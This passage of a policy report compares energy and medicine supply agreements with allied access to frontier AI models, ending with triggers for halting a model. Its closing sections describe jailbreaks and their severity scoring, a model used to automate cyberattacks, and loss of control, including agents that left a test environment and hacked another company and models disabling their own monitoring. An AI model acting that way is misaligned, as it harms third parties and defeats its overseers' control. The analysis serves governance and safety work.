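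Delivery was slow. By mid-October, IEA members had released about 330 million barrels, and about 100 million were still to come because some members were giving more than they had pledged (Xinhua, 2026, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*). Roughly 1.1 billion barrels remained in reserve (Fitzgerald, 2026, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*). But diesel prices had reached records in many countries, and the members agreed to speed up the release and put diesel first (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*).

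Some of the rationing also happened through high prices. World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026) reports that in June the agency expected world oil consumption to fall by 1.1 million barrels a day over the year, partly because fuel had become so expensive. Rationing by price favours whoever can pay most, which the treaty's formula was meant to avoid.

Governments seem much more willing to release oil from a reserve than to make their own companies hand over oil already on its way to them. Part of the 1974 idea survives, though, because each member's contribution to a release is still generally proportional to its share of the group's oil consumption.

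### A fixed share of exports under NAFTA

The oil treaty shares a loss among its members, while the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) limited how an exporter could restrict its partner's supply. Article 605, in Global Affairs Canada's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*, allowed a country to restrict energy exports for reasons such as a shortage or conservation. However, the country could not reduce the share of its total supply available to its partner below the share of the previous 36 months. It also could not use taxes, licences or minimum prices to charge the partner more than its own consumers, or force a disruption of normal supply channels. Mexico was exempt, so the rule applied only between Canada and the United States.

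Suppose Canada had supplied 5 million barrels a day over those three years, with 3 million, or 60%, going to the United States. If Canadian supply fell to 4 million barrels a day and Canada limited exports, it would have to leave at least 60% of that, or 2.4 million, available to American buyers. At that minimum, Canadians and all other buyers would have 1.6 million instead of 2 million, so the American supply and everyone else's would each fall by 20%.

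The agreement also kept Canada and the United States from escaping the rule simply by declaring a security problem. Article 607 allowed security restrictions on energy in four cases: to supply the military or fulfil a critical defence contract, to respond to an armed conflict involving the country imposing them, to carry out nuclear non-proliferation policy, and to deal with direct threats to the supply of nuclear materials for defence. A broad appeal to the "national interest", which is enough to cancel an American arms sale, would not have qualified.

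Article 605 closely resembles access parity for AI models. Both allow the supplier to cut as much as it likes if it cuts equally at home, and neither guarantees a minimum. But Article 605 measured a quantity against past trade, while parity compares what is on offer at home and abroad today.

The June order, as Lutnick wrote it, would have broken an AI version of Article 605. But once Anthropic had shut Fable down for everyone, the rule would not have helped allies, because a guaranteed 60% share gives an ally nothing when there is no supply.

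The three countries left the rule out of the successor agreement they signed in November 2018. Canadian campaigners had attacked the rule for years. The Council of Canadians' *NAFTA 2.0* (2018) discusses Canada's position under the heading "Thou Shall Export Fossil Fuels". Critics argued that a stable export share would keep Canada producing more oil and gas, including from its tar sands, when it needed to reduce emissions.

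That overstates what Article 605 required. Canada had no obligation to produce anything and could have reduced output for all its customers at once. But it could not have put Canadian homes first in a shortage, a rule that any government would find hard to defend. The United States was producing far more oil than when it negotiated NAFTA, so it needed the guarantee less. Canadian dislike of the rule and American indifference to it are the most likely explanation for its disappearance, though this has not been established. A country supplying AI could likewise tire of such a rule once its own hospitals had to accept cuts so that foreign ones could keep their share.

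### Fuel for India's reactors

The US–India agreement on civil nuclear energy sets no numerical threshold. It includes both assurances of fuel supply and a right to end cooperation. India had good reason to want the assurances. Under an earlier agreement, from 1963, the United States supplied fuel for two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, but it stopped after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. Chellaney (2010) writes in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that this left the plant "high and dry".

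The newer agreement (U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*, 2007) came into force in December 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*). In it, the United States promises to support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against disruptions over the reactors' lifetime. If supplies fail anyway, the two governments will call together friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. These are mostly promises to help India find fuel, and they do not commit the United States to deliver any particular quantity.

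Either country can end the agreement by giving one year's written notice and its reasons. The two must consult first, but the country that wants to leave can stop cooperating sooner if it "determines" that talks cannot settle the matter. They also agree to consider whether the trouble arose from "serious concern about a changed security environment" or in response to similar actions by other states. The clause does not mention nuclear tests, but it would apply to an Indian test that followed one by Pakistan or China.

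Once cooperation ends, the United States can ask for its nuclear material and equipment back. It must first consult India, with special attention to keeping the reactors running, and pay the market value and the costs of removal. Compared with its position at Tarapur, India has gained time, other suppliers and the prospect of a fuel stockpile. The stockpile probably helps India the most, since India could keep using it after relations with Washington collapsed.

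The two governments disagreed about what the assurances covered before the agreement took effect. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares their statements. American officials told Congress that the assurances applied only to disruptions that were not India's fault, and that the United States could stop supplying fuel immediately if India tested a weapon. The chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission had said that cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly".

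The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* argues that the fuel assurances would end with the agreement. The agreement's text mostly supports this. The only fuel provision that survives termination is a paragraph on inspections and India's undefined "corrective measures", so the promises about a reserve and other suppliers would lapse. India could cite another clause, under which the rules on ending cooperation are not meant to reduce its rights to fuel assurances.

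An AI agreement would have to settle this point in advance. Washington might halt a model because an ally's telecommunications company had let intruders use it, and the ally would want to know whether its assurances still applied. The agreement could easily copy the duty to consider the other side's security, which would occasionally be useful. An ally under cyberattack may need Mythos to find the flaws its enemy is exploiting, and the supplier state would have to consider that need before switching the model off, though it could still do so.

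### A reassurance to gas buyers

American companies need the Energy Department's permission to export natural gas. For countries without a suitable free trade agreement, the department first considers whether the exports are in the public interest. By June 2018 it had issued 29 final long-term permissions for exports to these countries, each for 20 years. Every one contained a reminder that the department could amend or rescind it, and the department said it could not list all the circumstances in which it might. This worried foreign buyers and the banks that finance export terminals.

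In its *Policy Statement Regarding Long-Term Authorizations to Export Natural Gas* (2018), the U.S. Department of Energy promised to uphold export permissions for their full term. It wrote that it "does not foresee a scenario" in which it would rescind one, but it kept the power to do so. Its strongest evidence was that it had never rescinded a long-term permission for exports to countries without a U.S. free-trade agreement. It had cancelled one for exports to free-trade partners, but only after the company dropped its project and ignored the department for 18 months. When the Biden administration paused decisions on new applications in January 2024, it left existing permissions in force.

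The Commerce Department could publish a similar statement about AI models without negotiating with anyone or giving up its power to halt them. Allies would have less reason to believe it, because the Energy Department could point to a long history of restraint, while Commerce restricted Fable three days after its release. Gas exports also have American defenders, because a company that has spent billions on a terminal will fight to keep its export permission. Compute-for-access deals might give AI developers a similar stake in foreign supply, but hardly any exist so far.

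Even so, the Commerce Department could reasonably start by stating that it does not expect to restrict commercial models that remain on sale to Americans. Such a promise gains value each time officials could have broken it and did not.

### Rationing computing capacity

Sharing rules suit energy because people can divide and store it. A country with 10% less oil can cancel some journeys and use stored oil. Computing capacity is divisible too. If a power failure disabled a fifth of the servers that run Fable, Anthropic could lower everyone's usage limits by 20% or postpone less urgent work until night, and it would have no technical reason to cut off a whole country such as Belgium.

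An access agreement could therefore treat a shortage of capacity much as NAFTA treated a shortage of oil. Suppose British customers normally use 5% of the capacity that a developer sells to the public, and the total falls by a fifth. Britain would keep its 5% of the smaller total, and the US government would promise not to order a deeper cut. This would help with one risk Leicht describes, that a supplier short of computing power will limit foreign customers' access. A supplier that claimed a shortage would have to support the claim with figures and impose the same percentage cut at home.

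The ally could decide for itself how to spread the loss. Under the oil treaty, when one member is short, the others can choose to meet their obligation to it by reducing consumption or using reserves. Britain might similarly keep its hospitals' AI access at normal levels and make deeper cuts to marketing software.

NAFTA's 36-month baseline would be much too long for a market growing as fast as AI. If a country's share of a developer's capacity had risen steadily from 1% to 9% over three years, its average share would be about 5%, little more than half its current share. A one-month baseline would be fairer, although customers who saw a shortage coming could inflate their use beforehand to claim a larger share.

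Somebody would also need reliable figures on capacity, which developers have commercial reasons to keep secret. The oil treaty offers a precedent, since it requires governments to collect data from oil companies on consumption, stocks and transport, and to pass it to the IEA in confidence. This reporting is permanent, so the agency does not have to start collecting figures in a crisis. An AI version would need much more frequent reports, because a rule that took 24 days to activate would miss most outages.

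Storage is a harder problem, since nobody can stockpile a hosted model's answers to questions users have not asked yet. The closest thing to an oil reserve is capacity that the developer normally uses for something else. The developer could pause training its next model and use suitable chips to serve customers, which would delay its research somewhat. The IEA's history suggests that a promise to add capacity this way would last longer than a promise to take it from Americans and give it to foreigners. An ally might reasonably ask for both, but it should put more effort into the first.

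### Why danger cannot be shared out

Cutting everyone's access to a dangerous model by 10% would not make it safe. If a jailbreak lets Fable plan an attack on a power grid, the attacker would still have 90% of his usual access, and he may need only one good answer. Reducing output does lessen some dangers, such as the earthquakes caused by gas extraction at the Groningen field in the Netherlands, but the risk from a jailbreak depends mainly on who can use it and what they can get from it.

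Volume matters for some kinds of misuse. A usage cap could slow a laboratory trying to copy a model through distillation, or someone using a model to search thousands of systems for flaws. Even then, a supplier would do better to limit the suspicious accounts than to reduce every country's use by the same percentage.

Danger is also much harder to measure than an oil shortage. Two governments can disagree about how many barrels are missing, but they are both counting barrels. In June, Anthropic and the White House were not measuring the same thing.

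A sharing rule is therefore suitable when a safe model is in short supply because of a chip shortage, a damaged data centre, a power cut or a rush of customers after a launch. It does not suit a serious jailbreak or a model that acts against its operators, because the supplier must then be able to stop the dangerous function, or the whole model, for everybody. The rule would also expose some pretexts. If a government cut off an ally during a trade dispute and blamed a lack of capacity, the figures would show that the capacity existed and that others were using it.

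Halting a model for safety can cause a shortage. When Fable went offline, its users could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's models. Anthropic could run Opus on the servers Fable had left idle, but a rival that gained thousands of customers that evening would have had no such spare servers. If a more widely used model has to be halted, the remaining models may not have enough capacity for everyone, and their suppliers may be tempted to serve the home market first. An agreement can require suppliers to share the capacity of the safe models, though it cannot sensibly require anyone to share the dangerous one.

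## Supply promises and safety withdrawals in medicine agreements

Governments that buy medicines have to plan both for shortages and for products that turn out to be dangerous, and they mostly handle the two problems separately. A purchase contract sets quantities, dates and prices, while a regulator decides whether the medicine may be used and can withdraw it regardless of the contract. This creates a safety carve-out, meaning that the seller no longer has to supply a product once a regulator withdraws it because it may harm users. Because the regulator makes that decision, the buyer and seller do not have to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable.

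This arrangement came under strain in March 2021. The EU was demanding more doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine while several of its members had stopped injecting the doses they had.

### What AstraZeneca promised

The EU ordered AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. Under the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), the Anglo-Swedish drug company promised to supply 300 million doses at cost, with an option for 100 million more. The Commission, acting for the member states, agreed to pay €336 million up front.

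AstraZeneca promised only to use "Best Reasonable Efforts" to deliver the doses. The contract defines these as the efforts that a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need to end a pandemic "but taking into account efficacy and safety". Stopping a production line to investigate contamination would presumably not have broken this promise, but diverting doses to a favoured customer probably would have.

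Many cases fall between those two. AstraZeneca's main manufacturing problem was in Belgium, where the cells used to make its vaccine yielded less than expected. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* points out that the definition gives little guidance on low yields, whereas the EU's contract with CureVac expressly lists production yield as a factor.

Other clauses in the European Commission's contract cover what happens if the vaccine fails or hurts people. AstraZeneca had to deliver only after the EU had authorised the vaccine. If the company abandoned the project because nobody could make or give the vaccine safely, either side could end the contract. The member states agreed to pay most damages owed to injured patients, and they waived their own safety claims as long as the company followed manufacturing rules. These protections probably made AstraZeneca less afraid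 to report a side effect, though they also left it with less to lose if it overlooked one.

The contract leaves regulators to decide which side effects, and how many cases of them, would justify stopping the vaccine.

### The Brussels ruling

In January 2021 AstraZeneca announced it would deliver far fewer doses than planned, and by the end of March it had supplied 30.2 million. The European Commission sued in April. On June 18 a Brussels court issued a provisional order under Belgium's procedure for urgent cases (Maier-Lohmann 2021, *EU v. AstraZeneca*).

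The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) quotes the ruling at length, though the Commission was a party to the case and chose the passages. The court found that AstraZeneca had deliberately kept the output of one factory, Oxford Biomedica, for Britain. The contract counted British factories as European ones for this purpose, and this factory had twice the yield of the others. AstraZeneca had also guaranteed that it had no obligations conflicting with the EU's order, and the court concluded that it had apparently broken that guarantee by putting Britain first.

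The court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The penalty was more than three times the cost of making a dose, which was estimated in the contract at about €2.90.

Even so, the order required little beyond what AstraZeneca had already delivered. The Commission had asked for 90 million doses in the second quarter and a penalty that grew daily, DW reported. The order brought the total, including earlier deliveries, to 80.2 million doses, and AstraZeneca had already supplied more than 70 million. The company welcomed the ruling and said the court had also found that the EU had no right of priority over other customers, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*. The two sides settled in September with a schedule for the remaining 200 million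 doses and capped rebates for late delivery, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021).

American arms contracts also promise "best efforts", but the buyer cannot take a dispute to court. The EU could go to court, and the judge had specific terms to enforce because the contract identified the factories and ruled out conflicting commitments. A developer selling AI to Britain could similarly name the data centres that will serve British customers and guarantee that it has not promised the same capacity to anyone else. Those terms would help in a shortage, but not against an order from the US government. Even the EU's urgent case took almost eight weeks from filing to ruling, about three times as long as the Fable shutdown.

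### The EU's own export controls

The European Commission authorised the vaccine on January 29, 2021, and restricted exports of Covid-19 vaccines the same day. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021), a manufacturer needed export permission from the member state where it made the doses. The state could grant it only if the exports were not large enough to threaten deliveries under the EU's own contracts. The state normally had two working days to draft a decision. The Commission then had one more working day to object, and the state had to follow its opinion.

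The rules exempted many places, including Norway, Switzerland, Israel and Ukraine. They also exempted 92 low- and middle-income countries and deliveries through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. They did not exempt Britain, the United States, Japan or Australia.

Many of the exemptions lasted less than eight weeks. On March 24, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/521* (2021) suspended most of the exemptions for named countries, on the grounds that companies might be routing vaccines through them. EUbusiness counted 17 countries, including Norway and Switzerland, to which exports now needed permission. The poorer countries stayed exempt. The regulation also required officials to consider whether the destination restricted its own exports to the EU, and whether it had more vaccine or a milder epidemic than the EU.

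An exemption from American AI controls might not protect an ally during a shortage. The Commission had justified the original exemptions by citing solidarity and its neighbours' dependence on EU supplies, but it removed many of them when the EU's own supply ran short. The European Economic Area agreement, which covers Norway, did not prevent this. It generally forbids limits on exports between its members but allows exceptions to protect health.

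The Commission rarely used the power to refuse. In early March, Italy blocked 250,700 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia with the Commission's approval, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported. Italy's reasons included the shortage at home and AstraZeneca's late deliveries (Global Compliance News, 2021). By October 12, member states had approved more than 2,700 requests, covering 832 million doses, and refused one, according to *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2021). These figures may understate the effect, since a company that expected a refusal could choose not to apply. The scheme ended on December 31, 2021.

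It was still better designed than Lutnick's June letter. Exporters could read the test, and they knew roughly how many days a decision would take and that the rules would lapse unless the Commission renewed them.

### A share of production for the world

Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on May 20, 2025, to try to settle in advance how vaccines would be shared in the next emergency. WHO describes it as legally binding. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices.

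The promise covers only "safe, quality and effective" products, so WHO could not demand its share of a vaccine that regulators had rejected as unsafe.

The promise is not yet binding. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, under which they would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting products. They missed their original target of May 2026 and agreed to keep negotiating (WHO, 2026). After the September round, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that they still had not agreed on which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, or how to set up its advisory group. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on November 13,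 reported that they aimed to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027. The agreement would then take effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO.

These countries are negotiating over a product that does not exist yet, as allies would be if they sought access to future AI models. They agreed on a percentage fairly quickly, but the definitions and the mechanisms for delivering it have taken at least another 18 months.

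### Suspending a drug in the United States

American law, as set out in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services immediately suspend a drug's approval on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary must promptly notify the manufacturer and offer a fast hearing, which can come after the suspension. Only the Secretary or an acting Secretary can make this decision.

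Congress added the power in 1962, and its only known use was in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. A consumer group petitioned for a suspension on April 22, and the Secretary ordered one on July 25. He gave the manufacturers 90 days to end general sales and arranged limited supplies for the few patients who needed the drug.

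So this immediate power took three months to invoke and another three to take full effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. At that rate, it would have killed between 12 and 180 more if everyone had kept taking it throughout the 90 days. But the Secretary had a medical reason for the delay, which was that diabetics needed time to change treatment. One of his five criteria was the risk to existing patients of suddenly removing the drug.

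Doctors and patients sued to keep the drug. Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* refused to block the suspension. It held that a hazard can be imminent without being a crisis. It was enough that serious harm was likely during the 6 to 12 months that the ordinary withdrawal procedure could take. Corcoran also ruled that disagreement among respectable scientists did not make the suspension arbitrary.

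The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". A court that followed Corcoran's reading might allow an order against an AI model that was unlikely to cause harm for several months.

The government may rarely use this power because the threat of it works. Manufacturers usually withdraw a dangerous drug once the FDA asks, partly to limit later lawsuits. The government may also be able to use the power more narrowly than it did in 1977. In *Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), filed in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, its lawyers argued that the Secretary can suspend a supplemental application, which changes the terms of an existing approval. On that view, the Secretary could reverse a recent change and leave the drug on sale, much as a government might suspend a new feature of an AI model rather than the whole model.

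### Europe's urgent procedure and the transatlantic alerts

Under Article 107i of Directive 2001/83/EC, an EU member state can suspend a medicine on its own territory, before any EU-wide review, if it needs to protect public health urgently. It must give its reasons to the Commission, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the other member states by the next working day. The EMA's safety committee then reviews the evidence for the whole EU, normally within 60 days, and the process ends in a common decision. A similar rule applies to medicines that the EU authorises centrally, such as the AstraZeneca vaccine.

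The review can go against the country that started it. In January 2013 the French regulator announced that it would suspend Diane 35, an acne drug that many women took as a contraceptive, after linking it to four deaths from blood clots. In May the EMA's committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for a more limited group of patients. The drug returned to French pharmacies in January 2014.

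The EU and the United States also accept each other's inspections of most drug plants instead of repeating them, under a 1998 mutual recognition agreement revised in 2017. They run an alert system for quality defects and recalls. Each can still inspect a plant itself, stop a shipment at the border or take a product off its market without the other's consent, so neither has to rely on the other's judgement in an emergency.

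Even that much trust took a long time to build. The FDA did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all the EU countries until July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement, and the revised agreement initially left out human vaccines. Any mutual recognition of AI tests would start with far less shared experience.

### The suspensions of March 2021

Austria stopped using one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine on March 7, after one recipient died of a clotting disorder and another fell ill. Four days later Denmark paused all use of the vaccine, and other countries soon followed. Different levels of government made the main decisions, which had different outcomes.

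| Country | Who decided | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | National medicines regulator | One batch, March 7 | Vaccination continued with other batches |
| Denmark | National health authority | All use, March 11 | Dropped the vaccine from its programme on April 14 |
| Norway | National public health institute | All use, March 11 | Never resumed; the government dropped the vaccine in May |
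| Germany | Health ministry, on its vaccine regulator's advice | All use, March 15 | Resumed March 19; mainly for people over 60 from the end of March |
| France | President and government | All use, March 15 | Resumed March 19, for people aged 55 and over |
| Italy | Medicines regulator, after contacts between governments | All use, March 15 | Resumed March 19 |
| Spain | Health ministry | All use, March 15 | Resumed March 24 |

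Germany had the best evidence. Its regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, had found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. France and Italy acted within hours of Germany, probably in response. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, said the choice was political and that Italy had stopped because Germany and France had.

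The EMA had continued to advise that the benefits outweighed the risks. It reviewed the reports under its ordinary procedure for safety signals, which it ran much faster than usual, and gave its first conclusions on March 18. It found no increase in blood clots overall but could not rule out a link to rare clots combined with low levels of platelets, the cells that stop bleeding. Doctors had reported 12 cases of the brain clot in people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination, when the EMA would have expected between one and two. By April 7 it had reviewed 86 cases of rare clots, 18 of them fatal, from a period in which about 25 million people in Europe had received the vaccine. It listed the condition as a very rare side effect and still recommended the vaccine.

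The danger was real, but it did not justify abandoning the vaccine across the EU. The German regulator was right to take seven cases seriously, though the pauses delayed vaccination during a wave of infections and frightened people. Business Recorder reported that the clots increased public hesitancy and that the EU turned towards other vaccines, particularly the one from BioNTech and Pfizer. With hindsight, an age limit would have been better than a full pause, since Covid was much more dangerous to the old and most of the reported clots were in younger people. That was harder to see on March 15, because Germany had given this vaccine only to people under 65 until early March and so had little evidence about anyone older.

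Denmark and the EMA reached different but defensible decisions from much the same evidence. Denmark had few infections and enough doses of other vaccines. The head of its health authority said he would have used AstraZeneca's vaccine without hesitation if the country had been facing a severe outbreak.

The Commission kept pressing for more doses throughout. It opened a formal dispute with AstraZeneca on March 19, the day after the EMA's first conclusions, and tightened the export rules five days later. The EU could consistently demand a vaccine that some of its members would not use, because a company can be late with a product that is also under investigation. The contract did not stop any country from pausing its injections, and in June the Brussels court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million more doses despite the pauses.

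Allies had more reason to suspect a pretext in the Fable case than in 2021, because the June 2026 halt came from the supplier state. In 2021 the buyers halted the product themselves, to the detriment of their own citizens, so nobody could accuse them of using safety as an excuse to deprive a foreign customer.

### What an AI agreement could copy

The Commerce Department now handles both supply and safety, since it controls exports, promotes American technology abroad and houses CAISI, the government's testing centre. An AI agreement could separate the two by requiring a technical body with no role in trade to judge whether a model is dangerous and to publish at least a summary of its finding.

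Medicine regulators are only relatively independent. The American imminent-hazard power belongs to the health secretary, a politician, and in 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, then health secretary, overruled the FDA on an emergency contraceptive. The European Commission both negotiated the AstraZeneca contract and formally authorised the vaccine. But the FDA and the EMA had stated their scientific views publicly, so anyone could see when a politician departed from them. CAISI published no comparable finding about Fable in June 2026. Publishing such findings would be an easy reform and probably more useful to allies than a formal guarantee of independence.

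A supplier could also withdraw an AI model in stages, keeping it running for hospitals or vetted security teams after closing it to everyone else. The age limits and phenformin's restricted supply similarly kept a product available to the people who had most to gain from it. Austria's withdrawal of a single batch is a weaker comparison. The other batches might have been fine, but every copy of Fable is the same, so a jailbreak that works on one works on all.

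The alert is the easiest part to copy, because an explanation due on the next working day does not delay a halt. Under a rule like Article 107i, Washington could still have stopped Fable on Friday, June 12, but would have owed its allies an explanation by Monday. Any secret evidence could go to the allies' intelligence agencies, which already exchange such material.

Above all, AI regulators lack data. The EMA could calculate how many clots to expect because hospitals had recorded them for decades, and it could count the new cases because doctors report suspected side effects. Britain's reporting scheme dates from 1964. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many cyberattacks would happen without Fable. Attacks that a model assisted are also harder to count than clots after an injection, which usually bring the patient to a doctor, because the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

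That victim is also usually someone other than the user. A vaccine regulator mostly weighs benefits and risks to the same person. With a model like Fable, a German company might benefit while an American hospital suffers the attack, so two honest regulators could disagree even with the same evidence.

AI regulators don't need to wait decades before acting. The court accepted the FDA's estimate of phenformin deaths as sufficient grounds for a suspension, even though the highest figure was 15 times the lowest. The FDA had explained where its estimate came from, and the Commerce Department could have produced and explained a similar estimate for Fable.

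## Trigger criteria and who checks them

An exception for dangerous models needs a trigger, the finding or event that allows the supplier to use it. Lutnick's letter of June 12 gave no specific finding, so nobody outside the government could say what evidence would have shown that the order was a mistake.

A good trigger covers real dangers and is hard to use as a pretext. Officials can decide within hours whether it has been met, and someone other than the party ordering the halt can check that decision. These aims conflict. A broad criterion such as "serious risk to security" covers every real danger but also allows every pretext. A precise rule about attacks on power grids would exclude most pretexts but miss a model that helped someone make a virus.

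### Four kinds of trigger

An agreement could use a capability threshold, which a model crosses when tests show that it can do something dangerous. Developers already set such thresholds for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Crossing a threshold in these frameworks leads to more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, but the developer can still sell the model.

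Capability thresholds make poor emergency triggers because a model usually crosses them before release and then stays above them. Fable 5 was as capable on June 9, when Anthropic released it, as on June 12. If capability alone justified a halt, the US government could have stopped the model on any day, including at the start of a trade dispute.

The tests are also hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that changing a test's prompts can significantly change the results. It also cites the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. A capability threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models an emergency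 procedure should cover than for showing that a model is dangerous.

A second kind of trigger is a failure of the model's safeguards. This trigger has to depend on how bad a jailbreak is, because nearly every model has one, and a supplier that could halt any model with a known jailbreak could halt almost all of them. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

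Observed harm is much harder to fake. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes the US government's six-level scale for cyber incidents. Officials expect a level three incident to have a measurable impact on areas such as public safety or the economy. A level five incident poses an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. An agreement could allow a halt whenever a model contributes to an incident at level three or above.

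The drawback is that somebody has to get hurt before the trigger is met. The scale also rates the attack, so investigators would still have to show that a particular model helped, and most of that evidence is in the developer's records. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The account of that operation came from Anthropic, and an ally would often depend in the same way on the supplier's own company for proof that a halt was justified.

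The last kind of trigger is loss of control, when a model acts against its operator's intentions and the operator cannot reliably stop it. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they left a test environment and hacked another company. Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour, wrote in November 2025 that policymakers still had no uniform definition of loss of control. An agreement could list triggering events without defining the term, such as a model entering a computer system without permission or disabling its own monitoring software.

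Loss of control is a poor pretext for cutting off an ally, because a model that evades its operator is at least as dangerous in California as in Belgium. But a real loss of control is hard for outsiders to detect. Only the developer sees what its agents do internally, and it has reasons to keep quiet. A White House task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports should give the US government better evidence, but allies would have to negotiate for copies.

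An agreement would probably need all four, with a capability threshold to define which models it covers and a list of events that justify a halt. Of those events, a safeguard failure is the one officials faced in June and the one that now has a detailed scale.

### Scoring the June jailbreak

Anthropic is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with other companies. The latest published version dates from the start of July 2026, and Anthropic labels it an early draft. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes, and the sum places it in a band from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026) gives two of the company's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds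 of attack is a CJS-4, and getting a model to repeat a common tutorial exercise is a CJS-0.

On the public evidence, the "fix this code" jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would score roughly as follows.

| Axis | What earns a high score | The June jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that takes even an expert attacker well beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models found the same flaws; unknown for harder code |
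| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little effort between knowing the technique and running an attack | Mixed: the prompt was trivial, but the researchers built the test scripts by hand |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Unclear: the researchers needed about two days, but at first they told only Anthropic |

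Under the draft, a score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak a CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. But if officials thought the same prompt would expose flaws in harder code that no other model could find, they would score the other axes too and might reach a much higher band.

The discoverability score shows how unfinished the draft is. A technique that is very easy to find gets full marks, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Amazon's jailbreak was arguably both, so one honest assessor could give it full marks and another could give it zero.

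Capability gain is still the best part of the scale for an access agreement, because outsiders can check it quickly. Anyone with the report and accounts with a few other developers can run the same prompts through weaker models. The score also sensibly falls as other tools gain the same capability. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that exposed the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

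Other features of the scale suit a company's security team better than an agreement between governments. Assessors can raise the final score if they judge that the formula understates the real risk, but they can never lower it. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a score is open-ended and includes a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon. Cautious engineers need that freedom, but a government looking for a pretext could abuse it, so an agreement should require written reasons for any increase and let a reviewer reject them.

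The companies that drafted the scale also sell the models it will grade. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both test models for jailbreaks, add in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have a reason to score jailbreaks low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading, take reports from anyone, and notify the affected developers and governments at the same time. Most bounty programmes make researchers sign agreements that stop them from telling a government what they found, so a severe jailbreak might never reach the officials who are supposed to act on it.

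CNAS proposes a rival scale for the US government to use, with axes for universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can get hold of the technique). Depth is an interesting addition because it separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working while the model acts as an agent on a long task. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack and try it on other companies' models. Such tests would have answered the main factual question in June.

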